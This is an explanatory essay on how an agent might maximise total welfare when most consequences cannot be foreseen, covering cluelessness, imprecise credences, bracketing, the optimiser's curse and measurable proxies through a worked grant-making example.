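# Maximising total welfare when consequences cannot be forecast, and the use of measurable proxies

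## The problem: a goal that counts every consequence and an agent that foresees few

A total-welfare maximand is the sum of well-being, across all times, of everyone an action affects, treated as the quantity an agent should maximise. The idea comes from utilitarianism, a family of moral theories that say one ought always to promote overall well-being. Economists use versions of it to compare public policies. The goal is hard to apply because an agent can foresee only a small part of an action's effects, which reach people the agent will never meet and continue long after the agent is gone. Philosophers, economists and planners have proposed several conflicting ways to choose under that limit.

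### What the goal counts

*Types of Utilitarianism*, a chapter of an online textbook co-written by the philosopher Chappell, breaks the goal into its parts. Only outcomes ultimately matter, and only the well-being of individuals makes an outcome good or bad. A given amount of well-being has the same value regardless of the individual's nationality or species, or where and when they live. The value of an outcome is a sum, so improving five lives by some amount is five times better than improving one life by that amount. Classical utilitarianism, the oldest version, adds the "total view", on which one outcome is better than another if and only if it contains more total well-being. An agent can then do good by making existing people better off or by creating additional people with good lives. The agent therefore has to forecast who will exist as well as how they will fare.

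A firm that maximises profit needs to count only the revenues and costs of one business, in one currency. Harm to strangers or to later generations enters the calculation only where it changes a revenue or a cost. Profit is still hard to foresee. Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, described a manufacturer who is thinking of enlarging his works. He calculates what he can, but the final result is an "estimate", because the situation is too unlike any other for statistics to help. Even so, his narrow goal lets him ignore most of what his factory will do to the world, and in a few years he can check his judgement against his accounts. An agent that maximises total welfare can do neither, because every effect counts and there is never a date when someone could add up the result.

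An agent must also decide what counts as welfare before it can forecast the total. The Constitution of the United States names the "general Welfare" as an aim, but Manski (2025), in *What is the General Welfare?*, points out that neither the text nor later statutes and court decisions define it. Economists define welfare with a social welfare function, a formula that turns the situations of individuals into one number. Manski, himself an economist, worries that his colleagues often choose formulas remote from what people care about, partly because simpler formulas are easier to work with. He gives the example of leading economic models of climate policy, in which the planner minimises the cost of cutting emissions plus the damage from warming, both discounted to the present. These models use the discounted output of the world economy as a proxy for welfare, regardless of who receives that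 output.

The arguments that follow mostly set this difficulty aside and concern what an agent should do when it knows what well-being is and how to add it up, but cannot foresee most of the total.

### The standard and the method

Utilitarians distinguish a criterion of rightness, which states what makes an action right, from a decision procedure, which is the method an agent uses to choose. The instruction "maximise total welfare" could be read as either. Someone can accept it as the criterion and reject it as the procedure, and according to *Types of Utilitarianism* almost all utilitarians do so for everyday choices. A shopper who tried to trace the consequences of buying each brand of breakfast cereal would waste the morning, which would not promote well-being.

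The chapter borrows a comparison from the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong. Physics determines where a golf ball goes, yet golfers play well without calculating the forces before they swing. The comparison shows that a standard can coherently differ from the method used to meet it. It gives less reason to think an agent could find a good method. A golfer sees where the ball lands and adjusts the next swing, but an agent trying to maximise total welfare over all time sees only the early consequences of its actions, so it has much less to learn from.

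This distinction matters later because some of the proposed answers change only the procedure, while others cast doubt on the criterion.

### Expected value and credences

If rightness depended only on what in fact happens, nobody could know at the time of acting whether an action was right. The usual remedy is to rank actions by expected value, the average of an action's possible values, each weighted by its probability. For an action *a* and possible states of the world *s*, with probabilities *p(s)*, this is

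EV(*a*) = Σ *p(s)* × V(*a*, *s*),

where V(*a*, *s*) is the total value of the action if state *s* holds. A 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives has an expected value of 100 lives. A 50% chance of saving 150 has an expected value of 75, so the first option is better even though it will probably save no one.

The actual value of an act can differ sharply from its expected value. *Types of Utilitarianism* describes a doctor who treats a patient's chronic runny nose with a remedy that has a 1% chance of curing her and otherwise kills her. It cures her. The doctor chose the best option judged by what happened, but a reckless one judged by expected value. Many philosophers see no real conflict between these judgements, because the first identifies the outcome to hope for and the second concerns how to decide with the information available. An agent that decides by expected value therefore doesn't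 need to know the future, but it still has to supply the probabilities.

For most questions about the far future, there are no recorded frequencies to use, so the probabilities have to be credences, which are degrees of belief expressed as numbers between 0 and 1 that obey the rules of probability. A person may think it 0.75 likely that the world will have warmed by more than four degrees by 2080, yet have no reason to choose 0.75 over 0.7497. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) uses this example to introduce imprecise credences, which represent a person's beliefs by a set of probability distributions rather than a single one. The entry compares the set to a committee in which each member holds one precise opinion and the whole committee represents what the person believes.

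An urn problem that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961 illustrates the difference. An urn holds thirty red marbles and sixty that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. The probability of drawing red is exactly 1/3. The probability of drawing blue could be anything from 0 to 2/3, and so could the expected value of a ticket that pays 1 if the marble is blue. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and many of them would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability distribution fits both choices, because the first implies that red is likelier than blue and the second implies the reverse. A set of distributions can accommodate both as a preference for known odds. Researchers still dispute how common this pattern is, since some later experiments found it less often than textbooks suggest.

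Imprecise credences, which use a set of probability functions instead of just one, represent ignorance more accurately than a single number does, but they don't always determine a choice. Each function in the set gives an expected value for each action. If they all rank the same action first, the choice is clear. If they differ, "maximise expected value" no longer picks out an action, and the agent needs a further rule or has to choose without one.

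### From risk to unawareness

An agent's difficulty depends on what it does not know. In the mildest case, called risk, it knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities. A champagne maker cannot tell which bottles will burst, but knows roughly what share will and adds the loss to the price. Knight held that such a measurable chance is "not in effect an uncertainty at all", because a large enough business, or an insurer that pools many small businesses, can turn it into a fixed cost.

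Knightian uncertainty begins where an agent has no group of similar cases from which to derive a probability. The standard example is a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his works. Knight thought this was a matter of degree, since no two buildings carry quite the same fire risk and no business decision is entirely without precedent. He also insisted that people in the manufacturer's position judge how likely they are to be right and act on that judgement. He thought much of their confidence comes from experience, as people learn over the years how well they and others predict in a given field. That gives some support for acting on best guesses in business, but it applies poorly to total welfare, because nobody has a record of past predictions of total welfare to check.

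Under deep uncertainty, as Kwakkel describes it in *Managing deep uncertainty*, the agent or group making a decision does not know or cannot agree on how the system works, how likely its possible future states are, and how important the various outcomes are. A coastal city planning a sea wall to last a century may have engineers who disagree about how the ice sheets will respond to warming and residents who disagree about which districts are worth protecting. The goal of maximising total welfare settles in principle how important each outcome is, because it fixes what counts and how much, but it does not settle how the system works or how likely each future state is.

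Unawareness is more severe, because the agent has not thought of some possible consequences at all, or has only a coarse idea of them. *Beyond Uncertainty* (Steele and Stefánsson, 2021) gives the example of Iceland's first hydropower plant, built in 1904 without any consideration of the country's contribution to climate change. On the paper's definition, an agent is aware of a possibility only if they could take it into account in the decision at hand without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. An agent can therefore be unaware of undiscovered science or of a familiar point they have momentarily forgotten.

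In a stylised example from the same book, a conservationist must decide whether to release a moth to eat the prickly pear, an invasive cactus. Her decision table has two columns, one in which the moth eats the cactus and one in which it does not. It omits a third possibility, that the moth becomes a pest and eats native plants. Adjusting the probabilities in the two columns would not add the missing possibility. In the Australian case behind the example, the moth did destroy the cactus and the release turned out well, though other schemes in the country to control one pest with another did not. The Icelandic decision also looks better in hindsight, since the alternative was imported coal. Overlooked consequences can therefore count for an action as well as against it. Steele and Stefánsson add that people can often tell when they are likely to be missing something, even though they cannot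 say what it is.

### Measured effects, the remainder and a worked example

It helps to split the total value of an action into two parts:

V = m + r.

Here *m* stands for the measured effects, the part of the total that the agent can observe or estimate well, and *r* for the remainder. The line between them depends on the agent and can move, as when a good follow-up study shifts effects from *r* to *m*. The remainder includes effects on people alive today whom no survey reaches, as well as unforeseen effects in the future. The definition does not imply that *r* is small or that its good and bad parts cancel.

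Suppose a foundation has one large grant to make in a poor country. Option A buys bed nets against malaria. Option B pays for a reform of the health ministry. Option C splits the money between nets, support for the ministry, and a reserve that lets the foundation change course. The table gives the measured effects of each option and its total value in three scenarios, in units of well-being. The numbers are invented.

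| Option | Measured effects (m) | Total V, scenario 1 | Total V, scenario 2 | Total V, scenario 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: bed nets | 10 | 10 | 4 | −2 |
| B: ministry reform | 2 | 2 | 20 | −6 |
| C: mixed, flexible plan | 5 | 5 | 9 | 1 |

In scenario 1, the remainder is zero for every option, so the measured effects equal the total. In scenario 2, the nets campaign might draw staff away from local clinics, which would lower A's total by 6 units, while a better ministry might improve every later health programme, which would raise B's by 18. In scenario 3, the remainders are −12 for A, −8 for B and −4 for C.

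Measured effects rank two options correctly unless the difference between their remainders outweighs the difference between their measured effects. A leads B by 8 in measured effects. In scenario 2 the remainders favour B by 24, so B overtakes A. In scenario 3 they favour B by only 4, so A stays ahead of B, although C beats both. Each option comes first in one scenario.

The table gives the foundation more information than it would have in practice, listing every scenario and putting an exact number in every cell. Under Knightian uncertainty, the foundation could list the scenarios but would have no statistics for estimating how likely each one is. Under deep uncertainty, its advisers would also disagree about the numbers in the cells. Under unawareness, the scenario that actually occurs might not be in the table.

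Even with the table complete, the answers examined in the following sections lead to different conclusions about which option to take. An agent that counts only what it can measure picks A. An agent that assigns probabilities to the scenarios may pick B if it gives enough weight to the second scenario. An agent that wants a tolerable result whatever happens has reason to prefer C. Some philosophers conclude that the goal of total welfare gives no guidance for choices of this kind.

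Instead of trying to estimate V, the foundation could maximise a proxy, a quantity that an agent pursues in place of the real goal because it is easier to measure or influence. Possible proxies include deaths averted per dollar, the number of nets delivered, and the competence of the ministry, if the foundation found a way to score it. In Manski's climate example, which concerns the whole planet, the proxy is discounted world output. A proxy gives the agent a definite target, but it may diverge from V, especially when the agent tries hard to increase it. This tendency is known as Goodhart's law.

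What should an agent do when every consequence counts towards its goal but it can foresee only a few? Does such an agent end up pursuing whatever is easiest to measure, regardless of what it says it is maximising?

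## Acting only on the effects one can assess

The simplest policy for an agent that cannot foresee the remainder *r* is to leave it out and rank actions by the measured effects *m*. The foundation would then buy bed nets. Greaves points out in *Cluelessness* that people who weigh consequences usually do something like this. But total welfare includes *r*, so the policy needs a defence. Its defenders have argued that *r* is small, that it is zero on average, and that it should not count when nobody can tell whether it is positive or negative.

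### Whether effects fade

The philosopher G. E. Moore suggested in 1903 that the effects of an action fade. As time passes, events depend more and more on circumstances that the agent's choice did not affect. The action's own influence spreads over a wide area as small changes, while most things of great value or harm are large and local. Later differences would therefore rarely outweigh an obvious difference in the immediate effects. J. J. C. Smart was more confident in 1973, and compared remote consequences to the furthest ripples from a stone dropped in a pond. If Moore and Smart are right, *m* will nearly always rank actions correctly.

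In a 2000 paper, James Lenman raised the main difficulty, which is that many actions change who is born. He had in mind killings, abortions and decisions to have children, but Derek Parfit and Greaves extend the point to trivial acts. In Greaves's example, someone stops to help an old lady across the road. This slightly changes the timing of the rest of both their journeys, and they delay or speed up other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a delay of seconds is enough to change which sperm fertilises the egg. A different child is born, and everything that child does becomes a consequence of stopping to help. The number of people whose identity depends on the act grows with each generation.

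Some systems do absorb small disturbances. In *The Epistemic Problem Does Not Refute Consequentialism*, Cowen mentions traffic lights, which can even out the effect of one person's driving. But he thinks the identity argument holds even if only a few individuals are influential. If Hitler's great-great-grandfather had bent down to pick one more daisy, Europe would be very different today.

An agent could choose to discount later welfare, so that effects count for less the later they occur. Cowen notes that at high enough discount rates, most consequences stop mattering within about thirty years. But discounting changes the goal, because maximising total welfare means giving well-being the same weight whenever it occurs.

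### Cancelling in fact and cancelling in expectation

If later effects stay large, the good and bad ones are likely to cancel only partly, even when they are equally probable. Suppose an action has 10,000 unforeseen effects, each independently worth +1 or −1 with equal probability. Their sum has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 100, the square root of the number of effects, so it typically lands about 100 above or below zero. That is far less than the possible 10,000, but it grows with the number of effects, reaching about 200 for 40,000 effects. The average effect shrinks towards zero as the number grows, but total welfare depends on the sum.

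If one action has a measured advantage of 10 over another, and those 10,000 effects make up the difference between their remainders, the first action will turn out better only about 54% of the time. Greaves uses the same mathematics, the theory of random walks, to conclude that nobody can be much more than 50% confident which of two actions will actually have the better consequences. The 54% figure assumes that the effects are independent. If they tend to go the same way, the difference between the remainders is even larger.

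Because the remainder has a mean of zero, the expected advantage is 10, however many unforeseen effects there are. An agent that decides by expected value can therefore leave them out, even though they will probably determine how things turn out. Greaves notes in a set of lecture slides that the average net effect is zero, but its average size is far from zero.

This defence of acting only on measured effects depends on the good and bad possibilities being equally probable, and the agent needs some reason to think they are.

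### Simple and complex cluelessness

An agent is clueless about two actions if it has no justified view on which has the better total consequences. Greaves divides apparent cases of cluelessness into simple and complex ones. In a simple case, for every story about how one action might lead to some distant effect, there is an equally plausible story in which the other action leads to it. Helping an old lady might lead to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but so might walking past her. If the agent gives the two stories equal credence, they add nothing to the difference in expected value between the actions.

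Lenman objects that this relies on the principle of indifference, under which an agent should give equal credence to possibilities when she has no more reason to believe one than another. The general principle leads to contradictions. Someone who knows only that a book's cover is a single colour could give red a probability of 1/2, because the cover is either red or not, or 1/10, because she can list ten possible colours. Greaves accepts that the general principle fails but thinks some restricted version must hold. Without one, nobody could justify a credence of 1/2 that an unfamiliar coin will land heads, or draw conclusions from medical trials, whose analysis typically starts from a similar neutral assumption. She concedes that nobody may yet have stated the right restriction precisely. Her argument therefore rests on a judgement about particular cases, but it's hard to see what would justify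 unequal credences in the old lady's case.

Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, thinks exact equality is too strict a requirement, because helping the old lady does make it more likely that one will befriend her or fall in love with her son. He calls a case simple if the agent has no reason to think that the unforeseeable consequences of either action would tend to be substantially better. Such cases usually involve sensitive causation, in which a small change in the surrounding circumstances would break the link between cause and effect. A child conceived because of a delay at a crossing also depends for its existence on countless other details of that day, so it is arbitrary to single out the help as the cause. Friederich's test is easier to pass than Greaves's, but it establishes less. Even if the agent has no reason to expect a substantial difference, there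 may still be a small one, which could outweigh a small measured advantage.

In a complex case, the agent has some reasons to think that the unforeseeable consequences of one action would tend to be substantially better than those of another, other reasons to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other. Greaves's example is a donation to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes bed nets. Charity evaluators rank it highly by counting the deaths of children under five that the nets prevent. In the lecture slides, she supposes that saving one child costs $3,000, or about $50 for each year of healthy life gained. Saving children also affects the size of the population, both directly and through parents' later decisions about having more children, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be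 bad. Foreign funding might also weaken the pressure on governments to run decent health services. Greaves thinks these further effects almost certainly outweigh the 60 or so years of life that the child gains, but nobody knows whether they are good or bad overall.

The principle of indifference doesn't help here, because the arguments that the world is overpopulated and the arguments that it is underpopulated draw on different evidence about different mechanisms, so they are not symmetrical. Someone who finds the debate inconclusive need not give each side a probability of exactly one half.

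Simple cases can also become complex. The researcher Anthony DiGiovanni objects that an apparent symmetry breaks when someone discovers a new consideration. The foundation might at first think that its nets are as likely to have unknown benefits as unknown harms. Then a doctor mentions that net campaigns hire nurses away from local clinics. This counts against the nets, and nothing guarantees an equal and opposite discovery. A defender of the symmetry can reply that the loss of nurses is now a foreseen effect and the remaining unknown effects are still balanced. This reply works for an isolated surprise. But a foundation that has already met several such surprises has evidence about the ones still to come, and if some favoured the nets and others counted against them, the case is complex.

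Greaves herself is unsure how much complex cluelessness matters. Choosing a career, having a child and raising taxes to pay for schools all have the same structure, and most people make such choices without feeling paralysed, so the donor's discomfort may have some other source. Most people's ability to cope is some evidence that they can decide without settling *r*, though it doesn't show that they decide well.

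### Whether a large benefit can stand out

Cowen argues that large foreseeable benefits still count even though the distant future is uncertain. He adapts a case from Lenman in which Allied commanders must choose between two beaches for the D-Day landings. One beach is probably much better for the war, but they have no idea which. Landing at the first beach will break a dog's leg. Lenman doubts that this gives them more than an extremely weak reason to choose the other, given how much depends on the invasion. Cowen replaces the dog with a hundred civilians who would die at only one of the beaches, and thinks the commanders should clearly spare them.

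He explains the difference with what he calls the Principle of Roughness. A person who judges two complicated things roughly equal need not change her mind when one improves slightly. A newly discovered two-minute piano piece would not make Beethoven a better composer than Mozart, but fifty new symphonies as good as his Fifth would. Similarly, a large benefit can settle a choice despite an uncertain future when a small one cannot.

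It is hard to say how large the benefit must be. Cowen allows that greater uncertainty may call for a larger benefit, and for total welfare the uncertainty covers everyone who will ever live. On that scale, a child saved from malaria might be closer to the piano piece than to the symphonies. His most persuasive example, stopping a terrorist from detonating a nuclear bomb in Manhattan, doesn't isolate the immediate benefit, because he also expects the explosion to damage civilisation's long-run prospects.

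Cowen has another argument, which does not depend on size. There is some chance that humanity has only a short future, perhaps because an asteroid will strike, and then the immediate benefit is nearly the whole total. Cowen says that if we really cannot estimate any longer scenario, the short one should decide the matter. But the longer scenarios are still possible, so the argument needs a principle that permits an agent to disregard them.

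### Bracketing

*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an agent should set aside, or "bracket", the people for whom it is clueless about which option is better, and decide on the basis of everyone else. The agent has imprecise credences, represented by a set of probability functions. One option is better for a group of people if every function in the set gives that group an expected total welfare at least as high under that option as under the other, and at least one function gives a higher total. If some functions rank one option higher and some rank the other higher, the agent is clueless about that group.

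Their main example is a choice between the Against Malaria Foundation and the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to critically ill children. Saving a child is worth 10 and granting a wish is worth 1. Future people get −100 if natural resources run out and 50 if they don't. The donor thinks depletion has a probability of 0.3 if she pays for the wish. If she pays for the nets, her probability runs from 0.1 to 0.8, because she cannot tell what a larger population would do. (The paper gives 0.3 as the lower figure, but the nets could then never be the better option for future people, and the donor would not be clueless about them.)

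| Who is affected | Expected value if she funds nets | Expected value if she funds the wish |
|---|---|---|
| Child at risk of malaria | 10 | 0 |
| Child hoping for a wish | 0 | 1 |
| Future people | −70 to 35 | 5 |
| Everyone | −60 to 45 | 6 |

Neither option is better in terms of total welfare. Bottom-up bracketing compares the options for each beneficiary separately. The nets are better for the first child and the wish is better for the second, while the comparison for future people is unclear. The donor sets future people aside and adds up the effects on the two children, which gives 10 for the nets and 1 for the wish.

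In top-down bracketing, the donor finds every group for which the comparison is clear, and keeps those that she could not enlarge without making it unclear. If one option is better for at least one of these groups and the other is better for none, she chooses the first. Here the only such group consists of the two children, so she again funds the nets.

The two methods can disagree. Suppose option X gives Ann 1 unit for certain, and gives 10 units to either Bob or Cara, depending on an event whose probability could be anything from 0 to 1. Option Y gives Ann nothing, and gives 20 units to whichever of Bob and Cara would get nothing under X. Bottom-up bracketing excludes Bob and Cara, because it is unclear which option is better for either of them, and therefore favours X, which is better for Ann. Top-down bracketing includes all three people, because the comparison for the whole group is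 clear. Y produces a total of 20 units whatever happens and X produces 11, so top-down bracketing favours Y. Kollin and colleagues prefer top-down bracketing for that reason.

*Bottom-Up Bracketing*, a pseudonymous essay (Impartial Partially, 2026), defends choosing X. It argues that reasons to help come from individual people. Ann could object to Y because it makes her worse off, but given what the agent knows, neither Bob nor Cara could object to X. The essay supports this with an example of infinitely many people, with exactly one at each whole-number level of welfare. If everyone gains 100 units, there is still exactly one person at each level, so a comparison that ignores who is who shows no improvement, even though everyone is better off.

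That case gives a reason to keep track of individuals, but it involves infinite totals, and the totals for X and Y are finite and known. An agent that aims to maximise total welfare would give up 9 units for certain by choosing X. Someone who cares about what each person could object to may accept that loss. Top-down bracketing suits a welfare-maximising agent better, because it never reverses a comparison of totals that is already clear.

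Both forms can rank three options in a circle, with the first above the second, the second above the third, and the third above the first, because the agent may set aside different people in each comparison. A series of trades could then lead the agent to swap an option for a strictly worse one. Kollin and colleagues prevent this by having the agent first discard any plan that would require a choice with a clearly lower total at some stage, and use bracketing only among the remaining plans. They are not confident that this is the best rule, partly because it may undervalue gathering information that would make an unclear comparison clear.

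### Whether the grouping is arbitrary

DiGiovanni, a co-author of the bracketing paper, has also raised doubts about the idea. A donor might say that she is confident the nets save lives and clueless about everything else, and this grouping of effects favours donating. She could equally say that she is confident the nets slightly reduce the chance of one particular future with an astronomical number of happy lives, and clueless about everything else, and this grouping counts against donating.

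Both forms of bracketing limit this freedom by fixing the units in advance. If the units are whole people, the donor must consider everything that might happen to each person and cannot pick out a convenient effect. But someone still has to choose the units, and the choice can change the verdict. Kollin and colleagues consider people, short episodes within lives, and regions of space and time. A reader of the essay by Impartial Partially imagined an action that provides a tasty snack now, leaves broken glass that will probably injure someone in a century, and has large but unclear effects on the long-term future. If those unclear effects could compensate the injured person, bottom-up bracketing ignores that person and favours the snack. Another reader replied that nobody knows whether a snack improves a whole life either, so the eater should be ignored too. If the units are short episodes,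 the pleasure of the snack counts again, and the pain of the injury may too.

### Whether it still guides once distant people count

Kollin and colleagues argue that bracketing favours helping people in the near future, since agents are usually more clueless about distant effects. One objection is that some distant events, such as human extinction, are plainly bad. They reply that an agent can know this and still be clueless about whether its own actions make extinction more likely. Cutting nuclear arsenals, for instance, might raise the risk by weakening deterrence.

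But the people whom an action brings into existence are harder to set aside than the example of the two charities suggests. Clifton, commenting on the essay by Impartial Partially, describes Alice, who will have a happy life if the agent takes one action and will never exist if it takes the other. If never existing counts as a welfare of zero, the first action is clearly better for Alice, so the agent can't set her aside. The same is true of vast numbers of other possible people, some of whom would exist only under the first action and some only under the second, and the total over all of them is as unclear as before. The agent could instead compare Alice with whoever would exist in her place. Many of these comparisons would be unclear, so the agent could set them aside, but pairing people in this way fits badly with the idea that each particular person matters.

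Regions of space and time avoid the problem, because the same regions exist whichever action the agent takes. Clifton thinks they are much more likely to yield practical guidance, but he finds it hard to see why a region should matter morally. Impartial Partially answers that bracketing should give a verdict only where the people affected supply a clear balance of reasons. This position is consistent, but it leaves open whether a donor choosing between real charities would ever get a verdict.

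### What counts as assessable

An agent is therefore justified in acting on measured effects alone when its reasons about the other effects are symmetric between the actions. If it accepts bracketing, it may also do so in some complex cases. Either way, it may not ignore an effect merely because nobody has measured it. Greaves counts an effect as foreseeable, for the purpose of expected value, whenever the agent has clear overall reason to think that one action makes it more likely than another does, even if it remains very unlikely. An effect can be assessable in this sense without appearing in any survey or trial.

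If we leave out scenario 3, the expected totals for the foundation's two options, nets and ministry reform, depend on *q*, the probability of scenario 2, in which the reform benefits later patients. The nets have an expected total of 10 − 6*q* and the reform has 2 + 18*q*, so the reform is ahead whenever *q* is above 1/3. If the record of similar reforms supports any value of *q* between 0.4 and 0.7, the foundation cannot name a single probability, but the reform is ahead across that whole range. The foundation would still choose the nets if it counted only measured effects.

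If the range ran from 0.1 to 0.7, the foundation would be clueless about the total. Bracketing would not give it a reason to return to the nets, because later patients do better under the reform at every probability in that range, and only the size of their benefit is in doubt. The foundation could set these patients aside only if the reform might also leave them worse off and it could not say whether benefit or harm was more likely.

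## Estimating the total anyway with best-guess probabilities

An agent can put a single best-guess probability, or precise credence, on every scenario it can think of, including those it barely understands, and choose the action with the highest expected total, without setting any effects aside. If the foundation gives each of its three scenarios a probability of 1/3, the bed nets have an expected total of 4, the ministry reform 5.33 and the mixed plan 5, so it funds the reform. Different probabilities can change which option has the highest expected total.

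| Probabilities of scenarios 1, 2 and 3 | A: bed nets | B: ministry reform | C: mixed plan | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 4 | 5.33 | 5 | B |
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 5 | A |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 3.4 | 4.2 | 4.6 | C |

A small change in the probabilities can change which option has the highest expected total. If scenarios 1 and 3 stay equally likely, the reform ranks first only while the probability of scenario 2 is above 0.3125. That is about two percentage points below the equal weighting, and nobody knows a health ministry's prospects that precisely. The mixed plan ranks first between 0.167 and 0.3125, and the nets rank first below 0.167.

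Mistakes near one of these thresholds lose little, however, because the options on either side have almost the same expected value there. If the foundation funds the reform when the right probability is 0.25, it loses 1 unit compared with the mixed plan. The loss is larger when the guess is far off. If the right probability is 0.1, for example, the reform has an expected total of 0.2, compared with 4 for the nets.

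### Why use a single number

One argument is that anyone who makes a decision is implicitly forecasting what is likely to happen, as Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) puts it. If the foundation buys nets because nobody can know what a reform would do, it still acts as if it thought scenario 2 unlikely. If it wrote its probability down, other people could at least criticise that estimate. But a choice reveals only a range of probabilities, and an agent with no probability in mind could make the same choice.

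According to coherence arguments, credences should obey the rules of probability because this protects people from combinations of bets that are certain to lose money. Suppose someone will pay 0.60 for a ticket that pays 1 if it rains tomorrow, and 0.60 for a ticket that pays 1 if it doesn't. If she buys both, she spends 1.20 and gets back 1, so she loses 0.20 whether or not it rains.

Adam Elga's *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010) uses a pair of bets to argue against imprecise credences. The first bet loses $10 if some hypothesis is true and wins $15 if it is false, and the second wins $15 if the hypothesis is true and loses $10 if it is false. Someone who takes both gains $5 for certain. With a precise probability *p*, the first bet is worth 15 − 25*p* and the second 25*p* − 10, so at least one of them is always attractive. With a set of probabilities from 0.1 to 0.8, the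 first bet is worth anything from −$5 to $12.50, and the second anything from −$7.50 to $10. On many accounts of imprecise credences, someone with this set is therefore permitted to refuse each bet as it is offered, which means giving up a certain $5.

An agent with imprecise credences can reply that she should compare plans instead of single bets. If she knows that both bets are coming, every probability in her set favours taking both over refusing both. Coherence also doesn't determine which probabilities an agent should have. A donor who gives scenario 2 a probability of 0.05 and a donor who gives it 0.95 can be equally coherent, and they will fund different things.

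The practical argument for estimating anyway is that a weak forecast is better than none. Suppose two options differ by 10 units of welfare and the agent doesn't know which is better. A coin toss picks the better one half the time. A forecast that is right 55% of the time raises the expected result by 0.5 units, which would add up to 500 units over a thousand such decisions. This gain depends on the forecast beating chance. Without a record of forecasts of total welfare, the argument that it does has to rely heavily on evidence from other fields.

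### The optimiser's curse

Even an agent whose estimates are right on average will tend to be disappointed by the options it chooses, as Smith and Winkler (2006) explained in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Suppose an analyst compares three options that are all worth zero, and each estimate has an independent random error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The analyst picks the option with the highest estimate, which is usually one whose error was positive. That estimate is 0.85 on average, so the expected disappointment is also 0.85. Under the same assumptions, the expected disappointment would be about 1.5 with ten options and 2.5 with a hundred.

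The disappointment is smaller when the true values of the options lie further apart, because errors then less often decide which option ranks first. (In 2007 Smith and Winkler corrected some of their original figures, which came from a faulty simulation, but this pattern held.) When an agent estimates total welfare, however, its errors about distant effects may be far larger than the real differences between its options, so it is likely to have badly overestimated the option it ranks first.

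Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, a belief about how good such options usually are that the agent holds before seeing the estimate. If the prior and the errors both follow a normal distribution, the corrected estimate is

corrected estimate = *μ* + (*x* − *μ*) × *τ*² / (*τ*² + *s*²),

where *x* is the original estimate, *μ* and *τ*² are the mean and variance of the prior, and *s*² is the variance of the error. Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls every estimate towards the prior mean, and pulls noisy estimates furthest.

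If the prior has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, an option with an estimate of 2 and an error variance of 0.25 is adjusted to 2/1.25, or 1.6. An option with an estimate of 10 and an error variance of 24 is adjusted to 10/25, or 0.4. The second estimate was five times the first, but after adjustment it is only a quarter as large. Under the prior, a true value of 10 would be ten standard deviations above the mean, so the high estimate is far more likely to reflect an error than an extraordinary opportunity.

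One way to get the prior is to estimate the usual value and spread from all the options being compared, which is known as a hierarchical analysis. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, describes a second paper, published a year after Smith and Winkler's, that also treated the problem this way.

### Why a careful estimator may prefer what is well measured

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, applied this reasoning to donations in a 2011 essay, *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally*. Some donors were comparing charities using rough calculations, a few of which gave enormous figures for the good a dollar could do. Karnofsky argued that a donor should combine such a calculation with a prior about what charities typically achieve. The donor then revises that prior only a little after a rough calculation, however large the figure,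 but can revise it a lot after a careful study.

A donor who follows this advice will often choose the option with better evidence, as would a donor who counts only measured effects. But she does not value measurement for its own sake. In the example above, she thinks there is about a 13% chance that the second option is better than the first, and she would switch if a good study confirmed the high estimate. A donor who counted only measured effects would ignore the high estimate.

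A higher estimate should sometimes lower the donor's opinion. Suppose the standard deviation of the error is always as large as the estimate itself, as it might be when someone multiplies several guesses together. With the same prior, an estimate of 1 shrinks to 0.5 and an estimate of 10 shrinks to about 0.1.

The preference for well-measured options depends on using the same prior for every option. Suppose ordinary aid programmes have a prior variance of 1, but reforms of whole ministries have a prior variance of 100, because a few of them transform a country and others do great damage. The reform's estimate of 10, with an error variance of 24, now shrinks only to about 8.1, far above the well-measured option's 1.6. The foundation has to judge whether its reform is more like a typical charitable project or a typical change of government policy, and here that judgement decides which option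 has the higher estimate. A prior with heavier tails than the normal distribution, which makes extreme values less rare, would also shrink extreme estimates less.

Shrinkage also leaves the remainder, *r*, unchanged. A trial of bed nets may measure malaria deaths very precisely without providing any evidence about the nurses who leave local clinics or the future size of the population. The figure of 1.6 is therefore an estimate of *m*. It also estimates *V* only if the foundation expects *r* to average zero, and it has no good reason to expect that in Greaves's complex cases. Someone who insists on precise credences must also assign a number to the average of *r*, and can't get that number from a prior about malaria deaths.

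### How long effects last

The value of a long-term effect depends heavily on how long it lasts. The philosopher Christian Tarsney models this in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023). Longtermism is the view that what people ought to do depends mainly on how their actions might affect the very long-run future. In the model, an action puts the world into a state it would not otherwise be in, and later events can erase the difference. A new government might abolish the foundation's reform, or it might have introduced the same reform anyway. In both cases, the grant makes no difference from then on.

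If such events arrive at a constant rate of *λ* a year, the probability that the effect is still there after *t* years is e^(−*λt*), and the effect lasts 1/*λ* years on average. At a rate of 0.01 a year, the average is 100 years, though only about 37% of effects last that long and fewer than 1% last 500 years. An effect worth *v* units a year has an expected total value of *v*/*λ* units.

The agent counts later people's welfare in full and multiplies it by the probability that the action still affects them. This looks like discounting but leaves the goal unchanged.

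The foundation can use the formula to check its figures. In scenario 2, the reform's benefit to later health programmes is worth 18 units. That could come from 0.9 units a year with an undoing rate of 0.05, which gives an average life of 20 years. If reforms in that country typically last only five years, the rate is 0.2 and the benefit falls to 4.5 units. The reform's total in scenario 2 then drops from 20 to 6.5, and its expected total with equal weights drops from 5.33 to 0.83, well below the nets' expected total. The foundation could learn something about the rate from how long earlier reforms lasted.

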